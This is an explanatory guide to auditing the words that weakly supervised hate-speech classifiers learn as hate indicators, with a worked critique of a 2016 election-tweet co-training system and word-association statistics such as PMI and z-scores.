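# How to inspect the hate indicators a weakly supervised classifier has learned

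## How a classifier learns hate indicators from automatic labels

A hate-speech classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to be hateful. Platforms use the scores to remove posts or queue them for human moderators, and social scientists use them to estimate how much hate circulates. Nearly all classifiers of this kind learn from labelled examples. In ordinary supervised training, people read and label each example. In weak supervision, the labels come from a rule, a word list or another model, and nobody reads most of the texts.

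Automatic labels make training cheap, but they also mean that no person has chosen most of the words the classifier depends on. A hate indicator is any word, phrase or context that raises the classifier's hate score, whether or not it should. Some indicators are slurs, while others are names of religions or hashtags that were used as search terms to collect the data. An audit aims to find these indicators, sort them and, where necessary, train the classifier not to rely on the bad ones.

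### What the label means

Most researchers in the field use "hate speech" only for abuse that targets people as members of a group. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) defines it that way and distinguishes it from toxic speech, which is vulgar or profane text that need not be hateful. *THOS* (2023), which introduces a dataset of tweets, gives the example that mocking someone's religion is hate speech but mocking their favourite sports team is not. A personal attack can also fall outside the definition, because the victim's identity need not be the motive, as *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) points out.

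Datasets define harmful language differently. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) reprint several of the definitions in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*. OLID, a set of 14,100 tweets, labels a tweet offensive if it contains any profanity, insult or threat, whoever the target. Jigsaw, a large public set of comments from online forums, labels a comment toxic if it is rude or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) examined 135 datasets and found that 23 gave no definition.

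In a widely used collection of about 25,000 tweets that Davidson and colleagues released in 2017, the share that counts as hateful depends on how researchers treat tweets labelled offensive. The annotators called 6% of the tweets hateful and 77% offensive but not hateful, according to *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection* (2018). Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, count both groups as hate, which they warn is a simplification, and this raises the hateful share to 83%. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, count an offensive tweet as hateful if at least one annotator called it hateful and drop the other offensive tweets, which gives them a test set that is 53% hateful. Profanity would be an excellent indicator of hate in the 83% version but a poor one in the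 original.

### Why people automate the labelling

Hate is so rare that random sampling finds little of it. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets, representative of one full day on Twitter, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful on average across eight languages. At that rate, a team would have to read about 345,000 random tweets to collect a thousand hateful ones. Language models can label text faster than people can. Dang and colleagues had four of them label 240,647 web texts on a single graphics card, which took about 22 hours in total.

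The vocabulary of hate also changes. "Gammon", for example, went from meaning ham to being a political insult (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and most got worse at finding the hateful ones. The best model, GPT-4o, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 in its F1 score on hateful posts, which balances how many of them it finds against how many of the posts it flags are hateful. Some of that fall occurred because hateful posts became rarer in the sample, which lowers F1 even for an unchanged model. One small model labelled no posts hateful, and its scores imply that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample and under a third of the 2022 one. The case against fixed word lists is stronger. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) collected 19 everyday words that have picked up derogatory senses,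 such as "snowflake". Of the 117 senses these words have in total, 73 are still neutral.

Keyword lists also shape human-labelled data, because dataset builders often use them to choose what annotators read. Wang and colleagues count 73 datasets out of 135 that did so. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) observes that a dataset limited to posts with known hate words will contain no hate without those words. How much hate this excludes depends on the measure. In that paper's own data, gathered without such a filter, 14.6% of hateful posts lacked every word on a standard list. In *THOS*, about 55% of the hate speech contained no offensive language.

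### One round of bootstrapping

Bootstrapping is the classic way to get from a few words to a trained classifier. It runs in a loop:

1. Somebody picks a short list of seed terms, usually slurs, and a program searches a large pile of unlabelled posts for them. Every match gets the label "hateful". A random draw from the pile serves as "not hateful". These automatic labels are pseudo-labels, and some of them are wrong.
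2. A classifier trains on the pseudo-labelled posts.
3. The classifier scores the posts that have no label yet. Where its score is confident enough, the post gets a pseudo-label too.
4. The new posts join the training set, the classifier trains again, and the loop returns to step 3.

Shubeli and colleagues write the selection in step 3 as a formula. Let p(x) be the classifier's probability that post x is hateful. The post enters the training set if

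max(p(x), 1 − p(x)) ≥ τ,

with the label "hateful" if p(x) is at least 0.5 and "not hateful" otherwise. They set τ to 0.85. So a post with a score of 0.85 or more enters as hateful, one with 0.15 or less enters as harmless, and everything in between waits.

Finding the best round to stop at takes trial and error. *DefExt* (2016), a tool that uses the same loop to find definitions in scientific text, adds only the most confident example of each class per round. It did best after 20 rounds on one test set and after 198 on another.

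### How a group name becomes an indicator

Here are six invented posts. SLUR stands for a seed term aimed at Muslims.

| Post | Seed rule | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send the Muslim SLURs home | hateful | hateful |
| 2. Muslim SLURs ruin this town | hateful | hateful |
| 3. My Muslim neighbour got called a SLUR on the bus | hateful | not hateful |
| 4. The bus is late again | not hateful | not hateful |
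| 5. My neighbour makes great soup | not hateful | not hateful |
| 6. Good music in town tonight | not hateful | not hateful |

The rule gets post 3 wrong because it does not distinguish an insult from a report of one. The larger problem is that the labels do not separate the slur from "Muslim", since both words occur in all three posts labelled "hateful" and in none of the others. "Bus", "town" and "neighbour" each occur once in the posts labelled "hateful" and once in the others, so they carry no information about the label.

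Take a simple scorer that gives each word a ratio, its frequency in the hateful-labelled posts divided by its frequency in the rest, and then multiplies the ratios of the words a post contains. To avoid dividing by zero, add one to each count and two to each total. The slur and the group name both get

(3 + 1)/(3 + 2) ÷ (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

"Home", which happens to occur in post 1, gets 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2.

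The scorer then receives two unlabelled posts, "Muslim charity opens home for elderly people" and "Muslim family buys its first home". The only words in them that already have ratios are "Muslim" (4) and "home" (2), which multiply to odds of eight to one, a probability of 0.89. Both posts clear the threshold of 0.85 and enter the training set as hateful. There are now five hateful-labelled posts against three, and the ratio for "home" rises to 2.9. The ratio for "Muslim" rises to 4.3 while the ratio for the slur falls to 2.9, so after one extra round the group name ranks above the slur that brought it in.

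A harmless post is added to the training data as harmless only if it scores 0.15 or less. A post that names the group starts at 0.81 because of that word alone, so the threshold keeps out the harmless posts that would lower the name's score, and nothing else in the loop lowers it.

Six posts exaggerate, of course. In a real collection the random "not hateful" sample will include some ordinary mentions of Muslims, and these weaken the link. They do not break it as long as the name is more common beside the slur than in random posts, which is hard to avoid when the slur is aimed at that group. (The seed's own link to the label is an artefact of the rule too, and one repair is to delete the seed from the training texts.)

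This is called semantic drift. Over several rounds, a bootstrapped system moves away from the concept it started with. *Knowledge Base Population using Semantic Label Propagation* (2015) describes this drift in systems that extract facts from text, and notes that it gets worse with every iteration. Confidence thresholds are meant to limit it, but they filter out only low-confidence errors. Shubeli and colleagues took a classifier trained on one hate-speech dataset and adapted it to another using labels it had assigned itself, for six pairs of datasets. On average, its AUC fell from 0.672 to 0.647. (AUC is the chance that a random hateful post gets a higher score than a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing.) The drop is small, but adapting the classifier should have produced a gain.

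Correct labels may not correct a biased starting set if the classifier still chooses which posts get labelled. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, ran a loop in which every new label came from existing human annotation. All 50 hateful comments in the starting set targeted Muslims, and the classifier had to find hate against other religious groups. It ended up recognising 2% of that hate when each round labelled the comments it was least certain about, and 55% when each round labelled comments unlike those already labelled. The test set held only 63 comments with hate against the other groups, though the experiment ran 25 times. On a parallel task with news topics, almost every strategy found the missing part, so a biased start does not always persist, but it seems to when the target is hard to recognise, as hate speech is.

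### Co-training, and labels from a language model

Co-training is an older attempt to slow the drift. Two learners run side by side, and each labels new posts for both. *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech* (Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang, 2017) applied this to tweets from the 2016 US election, pairing a learner that detects individual new slurs with a neural network that processes whole tweets. In theory, the learners should differ as much as possible, so that mistakes common in one are rare in the other. Co-training would not have helped much with the six posts above, because both learners would have started from posts 1 to 3, which all name the group.

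The newer practice replaces the seed list with a prompt. Shubeli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 about each post in ten wordings and averaged the ten probabilities. They kept the posts where the average reached 0.85 for either answer and trained BERT, a much smaller model, on the resulting labels. These labels are far better than a word list's by the usual measures (average AUC rose to 0.861), and a language model can in principle tell post 3 from post 1.

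Language models also apply a labelling rule, but it is unwritten and varies with the model. *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that language models often disagree markedly about the same content. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that some instruction-tuned models label too little content as abusive, while chat models tuned on human feedback label too much. Combining labels from several models helps, but the result depends on how they are combined. With the same four models and 240,647 texts, Dang and colleagues got 4,717 hateful texts when two of the four votes were enough, and 3,122 when a program trained on human labels weighed the votes.

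The wording of the prompt also affects the labels. When Casanova and colleagues gave nine models definitions from the wrong dataset, the change in the share of texts flagged ranged from a 12-point drop to a 13-point rise, but the models' stated confidence hardly changed. A confidence threshold may therefore not remove bad labels reliably, although Shubeli and colleagues take confidence from the model's internal probabilities, which may behave differently. A plausible total doesn't show that the individual labels are correct either. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), one model matched the true share of hateful tweets exactly while missing 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagging 23.9% of the harmless ones.

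### Four kinds of learned indicator

Slurs and dehumanising language, such as calling people subhuman, are the indicators closest to what the classifier is meant to detect. But a slur can have a second, innocent meaning, its targets may have reclaimed it, or the post may be quoting someone. Tonneau and colleagues found that the best available classifiers wrongly flagged some tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, though more of their false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful.

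Identity terms name a social group and are not hateful in themselves. The classifier learns them as hate indicators the same way it learned "Muslim" above, and this happens even with human labels. *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (Chapagain, 2025) lists "black" alongside slurs among the frequent words in the hateful part of a merged collection of 1.2 million comments.

Topic and event words come from what people were arguing about when the posts were written. The 2016 election system picked up "supremacist" and "Zionism", words that also occur in news reports, scholarship and posts against racism. Their link to hate can weaken when people start arguing about other things.

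Some indicators are traces of data collection, which reflect the researchers' choices and have little to do with how people express hate. Gao and colleagues point out that in one earlier, widely used dataset nine users wrote all 1,972 racist tweets, and that most of the sexist tweets concern a single Australian television show. A classifier can do well on such data by learning the habits of those nine users. In HatEval, a dataset about hate against women and immigrants, certain hashtags occur with the hateful label at different rates in the official training and test sets, so Shubeli and colleagues made their own split. These skews are hard to predict. Silcock and Löwe mention that searching for "birth control" brings in mostly Catholic perspectives, though it looks like a safe term for finding news about contraception.

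One precaution is to collect part of the data without a keyword search. *GENDIS* (2026), a set of YouTube comments on gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, has 1,500 comments per country from a keyword search and another 1,500 drawn at random. A model that has only learned the search terms should do noticeably worse on the random half.

A word can belong to more than one kind. The name of the television show is both a topic word and a collection trace. Newer data may fix the topic problem, but fixing the collection problem requires data gathered in another way.

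### Three questions for the audit

Counting shows whether a word is associated with a label in the data, and requires no model. Chapagain's list of frequent words is a count of this kind, and it shows what a classifier could have learned from those comments.

Word counts can't show whether the model uses a word. Suppose two classifiers are trained on the six posts, and one reacts only to the slur while the other reacts only to "Muslim". Both reproduce all six pseudo-labels, but only the second flags "Muslim family buys its first home". To tell them apart, an auditor has to examine the trained model, or change its input and see how the score changes.

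Whether the model should use a word depends on the definition of hate and on what happens to a flagged post, so no measurement can settle it. A swear word is sound evidence under OLID's definition of offensive language, but giving it the same weight is a defect if the definition requires an attack on a group. "Muslim" is not sound evidence under either definition, because naming a group is neither an insult nor an attack. The seed slur is harder to judge. It is good evidence in posts 1 and 2, but a classifier that treats it as sufficient will also flag post 3, in which somebody describes the abuse of a neighbour.

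## A worked case: the indicators learned from 2016 election tweets

The co-training system that Gao and colleagues built from the 2016 election tweets is a good case to study, though it is small and old by today's standards. Its rule for choosing words is simple enough to work through by hand, and the team sorted the chosen words into slurs and other words. Gao's master's thesis, *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Both Supervised and Weakly-Supervised Approaches* (2018), adds details that the paper leaves out.

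### Twenty seeds and ten million tweets

In a pilot study, the team found 31 hateful tweets among 5,000 random ones, or about 0.6%. To get more, they took slurs from three public lists, ranked them by how often they occur on Twitter, dropped the ones they considered ambiguous or outdated, and kept the top 20. One word they dropped was a slur for Roma people that had also become a fashion term. Most of the 20 are racist, sexist or homophobic slurs, but the list also includes "commie" and "islamist".

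The unlabelled collection was a random sample of 10 million tweets from 1 to 24 October 2016. The seeds matched 8,866 of these, fewer than one in a thousand, and both learners started from those tweets.

The word learner looked for single words that were far more common in the hateful-labelled tweets than in the whole collection. Once it accepted a word, every tweet containing that word got the hateful label.

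The other learner was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a text one word at a time and carries information forward, so that combinations of words can affect the score. It trained on the hateful-labelled tweets plus ten times as many random tweets, which counted as harmless. The LSTM labelled a tweet hateful if it scored 0.9 or more. Gao and colleagues chose the ratio and the high threshold to make the LSTM less likely to label tweets hateful.

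Tweets that either learner labelled joined the hateful set, and the loop ran for four rounds.

### How a word gets onto the list

A word needed at least 10 occurrences in the hateful-labelled tweets and a score above 100. The score is a ratio of two frequencies:

score = (h ÷ H) ÷ (u ÷ U),

where h is the number of hateful-labelled tweets containing the word, H is the number of hateful-labelled tweets, and u and U are the same counts for the whole collection. (Other statistics for the same job treat rare words differently.)

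Suppose a word occurs in 40 of the 50,721 tweets that carried the hateful label at the start of round 4, and in 60 of all 10 million. Its score is

(40 ÷ 50,721) ÷ (60 ÷ 10,000,000) ≈ 131,

so the learner accepts it.

The formula can also be written as (h ÷ u) × (U ÷ H). The first part is the share of the word's uses that fall in hateful-labelled tweets, here 40 out of 60. The second part is the same for every word and shrinks as the hateful set grows. With a fixed threshold of 100, a word therefore needs a larger share in each round, as the last column below shows. This assumes that the 10 million tweets include those already labelled hateful.

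| Round | Hateful-labelled tweets at the start | New tweets from learned words | New tweets from the LSTM | Share of a word's uses needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,866 | 422 | 3,490 | 9% |
| 2 | 12,776 | 4,890 | 13,970 | 13% |
| 3 | 27,274 | 6,299 | 21,579 | 27% |
| 4 | 50,721 | 9,895 | 22,768 | 51% |

In round 1, a word could pass the test even if more than 90% of its uses were outside the hateful set. This probably did limited damage, because the words accepted in that round brought in only 422 tweets. By round 4 the test was much stricter, but the hateful label had become less reliable. The hateful set must have held at least 73,489 tweets when the loop ended, although the pilot's rate implies only about 62,000 hateful tweets in the whole collection. That estimate is rough because the pilot included just 31 hateful tweets.

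The table also shows that the two learners soon began to overlap. The totals imply that only two of the new tweets in round 1 came from both learners. In round 2, the LSTM also flagged 4,362 of the 4,890 tweets that the learned words brought in.

### How a group name passes the same test

The rule gives some protection to common group names but none to rare ones. A name that occurs in one in 500 tweets would have to occur in one in five tweets labelled hateful to score 100, and a word that occurs in more than 1% of all tweets can never pass.

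In an invented example, the name of a small religious community occurs in 90 of the 10 million tweets. At the start of round 3, 20 of those tweets are labeled hateful because they also contain a seed. The name scores (20 ÷ 27,274) ÷ (90 ÷ 10,000,000) ≈ 81, and the learner rejects it. During round 3, the LSTM flags 30 more tweets containing the name. In round 4, the name scores (50 ÷ 50,721) ÷ (90 ÷ 10,000,000) ≈ 110, and the learner adds it to the list.

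The result of this calculation is the same whether the 50 tweets attack the community or describe abuse of its members. The name passed only because the LSTM had flagged more of the tweets that mention it, so one learner can learn a rule from the other's errors.

Acceptance is also hard to undo. The remaining 40 tweets now get the hateful label too, so every use of the name is in the hateful set. The name then has the highest possible score, and the test cannot detect the mistake.

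### When to stop

Gao and colleagues planned to stop once the LSTM's precision, the share of its flags that are right, fell below 0.6 on the human-labelled tweets from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016). Those tweets are a poor match for the task in several ways.

About 32% of the 16,914 tweets in the labelled dataset are racist or sexist, compared with 0.6% of random tweets. Two of the 20 seeds were also search terms used to collect the dataset. Its labelling criteria count any tweet that uses a racist or sexist slur as offensive, so a classifier that reacts to slurs will look precise on it.

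The finished system had a precision of 0.626 and a recall of 0.258 on this set (recall is the share of hateful tweets that a system finds), which implies that it flagged about 7% of the harmless tweets. Its measured precision on the election tweets was 42%. The same error rates would have given only about 2% on random tweets, but few random tweets resemble the harmless ones in the labelled set. A threshold of 0.6 on the labelled set therefore gave little information about how the loop was doing on ordinary tweets.

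### How well the system worked

For the main test, the team ran every system on 62 million tweets posted between 25 October and 15 November. That was too many to label by hand, so a person labelled samples of the flagged tweets to estimate precision. To estimate recall, the team assumed that 0.6% of the tweets, or about 370,000, were hateful.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tweets flagged |
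|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full two-path system | 0.422 | 0.580 | 0.489 | 509,897 |
| Its LSTM | 0.419 | 0.546 | 0.474 | 483,298 |
| Its word list | 0.565 | 0.398 | 0.468 | 261,183 |
| LSTM bootstrapped alone | 0.229 | 0.303 | 0.261 | 491,421 |
| Word list bootstrapped alone | 0.318 | 0.143 | 0.197 | 166,535 |
| LSTM trained on human labels | 0.791 | 0.132 | 0.228 | 62,226 |
| Logistic regression trained on human labels | 0.088 | 0.328 | 0.139 | 1,380,825 |

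The best-supported result is that each learner did better with co-training than alone. The LSTM flagged roughly the same number of tweets either way, but its precision was 42% after co-training and 23% after training on its own labels.

Tweets were also more likely to be hateful when both learners flagged them. Gao explains that the team labelled 1,000 tweets from each of three groups. The published totals imply that about 58% of the tweets flagged by both learners were hateful, against 47% of those flagged only by the word list and 27% of those flagged only by the LSTM. Shubeli and colleagues found something similar with newer models. BERT's own confident labels lowered its average AUC, but the labels on which it agreed most closely with Llama 3 raised it from 0.672 to 0.778.

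The full system compares less favourably with the LSTM trained on human labels than the F1 scores suggest. It found 4.4 times as many hateful tweets, but it also flagged almost 23 times as many harmless ones, about 295,000 against 13,000. A researcher looking for new forms of hate might accept that many false positives, but a platform that deletes flagged posts should not.

The recall figures are also uncertain, because they all depend on the 31 hateful tweets from the pilot. A 95% interval around that count puts the full system's recall between about 0.39 and 0.82. The ranking of the systems doesn't change, because they all share the same estimate.

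Precision depends on the annotators' judgments. Two annotators agreed closely on the first 1,000 tweets, but one then left the project and the other labelled the remaining samples alone. Their definition covered tweets that spread a stereotype while discussing hate speech, so some tweets that quote an insult to discuss it may have counted as correct flags.

### What the 306 words were

The word learner accepted 306 words. Gao and colleagues found 45 of them in existing slur databases. They judged another 86 to be strong slurs that the databases lacked, which is a success for a system that started from 20. The other 175, or 57% of the list, were related to discussions of identity and politics.

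Gao describes these words in more detail but gives no counts. Some, such as "deplorables", had become insulting through current events. People use others, such as "bigot" and "racist", to criticise hate speech. A few, including "noun" and "verb", had nothing to do with hate.

The odd indicators "noun" and "verb" may have come from language-learning tweets that matched the seed words. The 30 most frequent hashtags in the flagged tweets include #Vocab, #Spanish and #Latin. One seed, n\*gro, is the ordinary Spanish word for black, and another, ch\*nk, has an innocent English meaning that a word-of-the-day account might well define. Neither the paper nor the thesis includes a check of the tweets these indicators came from, which would have taken a few minutes and settled the question.

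The boundary between the 86 slurs and the other 175 words is also unclear. The paper lists 20 of the new words as examples of slurs, including "jihadists", "heretics", "scumbag" and "facist" (a misspelling), but the thesis gives "facist" as an example of a word that draws attention to hateful speech. "Scumbag" is an insult, but it doesn't target a group. Under the usual definition of hate speech, the share of sound indicators on the list could be below the 43% estimated from the counts.

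Each word on the list matters because the rule counted any tweet containing it as hateful. It would label both "I am reading a history of Zionism" and "Calling her that was racist" as hateful.

The 57% figure can't be applied to the matched tweets, because a rare slur might match ten tweets while a political word matches thousands, and the seeds add matches of their own. The measured precision of the word list implies that about 114,000 of its 261,183 matches were harmless, but the team did not break the errors down by word. The most useful addition to their audit would have been a table showing how many tweets each word matched and what share of a small sample was hateful, since a few common words might account for most of the errors.

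Gao reports a different kind of drift after three rounds, when the learner began to pick up football terms and lyrics from Beyoncé's song "Formation". Football fans swear at rival teams, and some popular songs contain racial slurs, so the words around the swearing and slurs looked like indicators. Gao suggests inspecting the learned words by hand after every round, which takes some human effort but should make the list much more precise.

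Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, did check the words by hand. Their system also expands a list of slurs by finding words that occur in similar contexts. They removed "India" from their seed words, although the slur database Hatebase lists it, because it would have brought in the names of other countries. They then checked every new word and rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant. Manual checking has limits too, since Ali and colleagues count "typical sigma behavior" among the posts their system correctly flagged, and other checkers might well disagree.

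### The seeds were part of the problem

Some of the system's errors were there from the start, although Gao and colleagues attribute its errors to semantic drift. Their examples of ambiguous slurs include ch\*nk, which can also mean a narrow opening, and n\*gro, which is also part of place names. Both words were seeds, so a tweet that used either one innocently got the hateful label before the first round began.

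Screening did not catch them, and it is hard to say how common such words are. Franzese and colleagues matched 6,696 words from nine lists of abusive and offensive language to entries in Wiktionary. At least 2,503 had both a sense tagged as derogatory or offensive and a neutral one. A language model given only the definitions classified 522 of those as having both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning.

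"Islamist" is a different problem because it is the standard term for supporters of political Islam, and journalists use it routinely. As a seed, it made every news report about an Islamist party an example of hate. "Commie" is an insult, but usually a political one. With seeds like these, a list full of political words may not be evidence of drift, because the learner was finding words similar to its seeds. The paper does not report how many of the first 8,866 tweets each seed matched. Running the loop again without "islamist" would show how much of the list depended on it.

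### Nobody examined the LSTM's cues

The audit covered only the word list, yet the LSTM flagged 95% of the tweets that the full system called hateful. The LSTM's cues are harder to list because it has no separate rule for each word. It had learned something besides the seeds, since the 3,490 tweets it added in round 1 came from a collection in which every tweet matching a seed was already labeled. The paper does not establish what else it had learned.

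It instead offers two flagged tweets that contain no listed word, with the comment that their hatefulness comes from their overall meaning. That comment describes the tweets fairly, but it is not evidence about the LSTM. Gao prints five such tweets, and four of them mention a religion, a religious practice or a racial group. A network that had learned only to react to those mentions would also have flagged those four.

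Another result in the thesis gives some reason to suspect this. Classifiers trained on human-labelled comments from the Fox News website were more likely to flag a comment wrongly when it mentioned Muslims or Black Lives Matter several times. Those were different models with different training data, so the finding doesn't carry over directly. Methods for interpreting neural classifiers could have tested the suspicion on the LSTM itself.

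The published counts do not fully agree either. Gao and colleagues report that 172,137 of the tweets the LSTM flagged contain neither a seed nor a learned word, but a table in the same paper lists 248,714 tweets that the LSTM flagged and the word list did not. If the word list consisted of the seeds and all the learned words, the two counts should be equal. The paper does not explain the difference of 76,577. Perhaps the list used for matching was shorter than the list of 306, in which case the audited words are not exactly the ones the system used.

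The discrepancy affects the claim that the LSTM finds hate without explicit slurs. Depending on the count, 36% or 51% of the tweets it flagged contained no listed word. Most of these flags were probably wrong, because the implied precision for tweets that only the LSTM flagged is 27%. At that rate, the larger group contains about 67,000 hateful tweets.

### What the errors could do to the election findings

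Gao and colleagues also used the system to study the election. They report a spike in tweets flagged as hateful between 7 and 12 November, both in number and as a share of all tweets, and conclude that partisan conflict often fuels hate speech.

That may be true, but the spike could also have come from a rise in political argument. The classifier learned words like "supremacist", "bigot" and "racist", which people use more when they argue about politics, as they did a great deal that week. Since 58% of all flagged tweets were harmless, the number of flagged tweets could have risen without any increase in hate. Looking at the share of all tweets doesn't rule this out, because political tweets would have made up a larger share too.

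Hand-labelling a sample of flagged tweets from each day would distinguish between the two explanations. If precision held steady through election week, the spike in hate was real, and if it fell, at least part of the spike came from the word list or the LSTM. The paper reports only one precision figure per system for the whole three weeks.

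## Finding the words that the automatic labels favour

The first step of an audit is to count which words in the training data go with the label "hateful".

### What to record about each label

An auditor needs a record of which seed term, rule or model labelled each training text, the confidence assigned to the label, and the round in which the text entered the training set. The record should also include the seed list, with a date and a source for each word.

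One entry per text is not always enough. In the election system a tweet kept its label permanently, but Shubeli and colleagues restart BERT from the same starting point and relabel the pool in every round, so a post can enter in round 2 and drop out or change its label in round 3. Their language-model labels are averages over ten wordings of the prompt. Ten probabilities of 0.86 give the same average as nine of 0.95 and one of 0.05, although in the second case one wording gave the opposite label. Storing all ten probabilities, along with the prompts and the exact model version, takes almost no space.

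The record lets the auditor count each source of labels separately. Suppose a group name occurs in 60 texts labelled hateful. If seed slurs produced 55 of those labels, the name appears in those 55 texts alongside slurs. If the classifier produced 55 of them in later rounds, those texts contain no seed, and the classifier was probably already reacting to the name or to something near it.

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, propose that every dataset come with a short "artifacts statement". The statement lists at least ten of the words most strongly tied to each label, the definition of the label, and the method and preprocessing used to produce the list. For weakly supervised data, it should also give the number of texts that each seed matched.

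### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the hateful share among texts that contain a word with the hateful share among all texts:

PMI = log₂(share of the word's texts labelled hateful ÷ share of all texts labelled hateful).

A PMI of 0 means no association, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. (The frequency ratio in the election system is the same quantity without the logarithm, and its threshold of 100 corresponds to 6.6 bits.)

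In an invented collection of 1.1 million texts, ten are labelled harmless for every one labelled hateful, so the base rate of hate is 1/11. The word "mosque" occurs in 200 texts, of which 60 are labelled hateful. That is 30%, or 3.3 times the base rate, so its PMI is log₂ 3.3, or 1.72 bits. The misspelling "vermine" occurs in three texts, all labelled hateful, so its PMI is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits.

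No word in this collection can score higher than "vermine", because the maximum depends only on the base rate. PMI values are therefore hard to compare across datasets, or across different labellings of one dataset. In the web texts that Dang and colleagues labelled with four language models, the maximum is 5.7 bits if a text counts as hateful with two votes, and 6.3 bits if the program trained on human labels classifies the texts.

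The larger problem is that "vermine" tops the list because of three texts, which could be one post copied twice. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn had the same problem in *Fightin' Words* (2008), when they compared how Republican and Democratic US senators talked about abortion. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the ratio for "April", which is not, was higher at 7.4.

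The usual fix is to ignore words below a minimum count, which the election system set at ten. Monroe and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the top of the list then fills with words that barely meet the minimum.

### The z-statistic

A better fix is to take the number of texts into account. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test for proportions:

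z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry the label, and p₀ is the share to expect if the word had nothing to do with the label. They work with balanced labels and set p₀ to one half or one third. Hate data are rarely balanced, so the base rate is the sensible choice for p₀, here 1/11.

For "mosque", z is (0.3 − 0.091) ÷ 0.0203, or about 10.3. For "vermine", it is (1 − 0.091) ÷ 0.166, or about 5.5. PMI ranks "vermine" above "mosque" because its association is stronger, but z reverses the order because there is more evidence for the association of "mosque".

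The z-statistic has its own weakness with very common words. Suppose "people" occurs in 100,000 texts and 10,000 of them are labelled hateful. The difference between that 10% and the base rate of 9.1% is negligible, yet z is 10.0, nearly the same as for "mosque". Since z grows with the square root of n, almost every common word will pass the test in a collection of several million automatically labelled texts.

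Collecting more data doesn't remove the associations either. Gardner and colleagues model a biased collector who discards a fraction r of the texts in which a word occurs with the "wrong" label, in data that would otherwise be evenly split. As the collector gathers more texts, the share of the word's texts with the favoured label approaches 1 ÷ (2 − r), which is two thirds when r is one half. A seed rule has the same effect as setting r to 1, because every text with the seed gets the label.

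It seems best to use z to decide whether an association is real and PMI to judge how strong it is. But weak associations of common words can still affect a model's predictions. Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single-word inputs, using two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, the models gave the favoured label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for high-z words than for low-z words; on the other, it was about 2 points higher. The high-z words included "for", "to" and "there".

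### Log-odds with a prior

Monroe and colleagues deal with rare words in another way. They compare the odds of a word in two groups of texts, but first add to each count the number of times the word would occur in an imaginary sample of ordinary text. This addition is called a prior. Adapted to hate labels, the formula is

δ = ln[(h + a) ÷ (H + A − h − a)] − ln[(o + a) ÷ (O + A − o − a)],

where h and o are the word's occurrences in the hateful-labelled texts and in the others, H and O are the total numbers of words in the two groups, a is the word's prior count and A is the size of the whole imaginary sample. The variance of δ is roughly 1 ÷ (h + a) + 1 ÷ (o + a). Dividing δ by the square root of the variance gives a z-score, and this is what Monroe and colleagues rank by.

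For the invented collection, we assume that texts average 20 words, that no word occurs twice in a text, and that the prior sample is a tenth the size of the collection. The prior count is then 20 for "mosque" and 0.3 for "vermine".

| Word | Texts | Labelled hateful | PMI (bits) | z-statistic | Log-odds δ | z-score of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mosque | 200 | 60 | 1.72 | 10.3 | 0.97 | 7.1 |
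| vermine | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.5 | 4.06 | 2.1 |
| people | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.14 | 10.0 | 0.06 | 7.2 |

Even with the prior, "vermine" still has the highest δ in the table. Dividing δ by its uncertainty lowers the word's rank and gives it a score of 2.1, much lower than the 5.5 from the simpler test.

The analyst has to choose the prior's source and size. Monroe and colleagues took word frequencies from Senate speeches on all topics, while *X-Blocks* (2026), which analyses explanations of how automated vehicles behave, takes them from its full corpus. For a weakly supervised classifier, the unlabelled pool is a natural source because nobody selected its texts by seed. The larger the prior sample, the more it shrinks the estimated difference for every word towards zero.

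### Testing thousands of words at once

An auditor who tests 28,000 words and accepts a 1% risk of error on each should expect about 280 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing it by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues applied it to a vocabulary of that size, which leaves a risk of 0.01 ÷ 28,000 per word, or about one in 2.8 million, so a word must have a z-score of about 5 to count as significant.

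"Vermine" passes with a z of 5.5, but it shouldn't, because the z formula relies on an approximation that holds only when n is large, as Gardner and colleagues mention in a footnote. The approximation gives the chance of three hateful labels out of three as about one in 46 million. The exact probability is (1/11)³, or one in 1,331. If the collection contains 5,000 words that occur exactly three times, about four of them will have only hateful labels by chance. For rare words, the auditor should compute the exact binomial probability. A word whose texts are all labelled hateful then needs at least seven texts to pass.

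Both versions of the test also assume that the texts are independent, which social media posts often aren't. If one user wrote 40 of the 60 hateful-labelled texts with "mosque", the evidence is much weaker than a z of 10.3 suggests. Removing duplicates and counting authors as well as texts both help.

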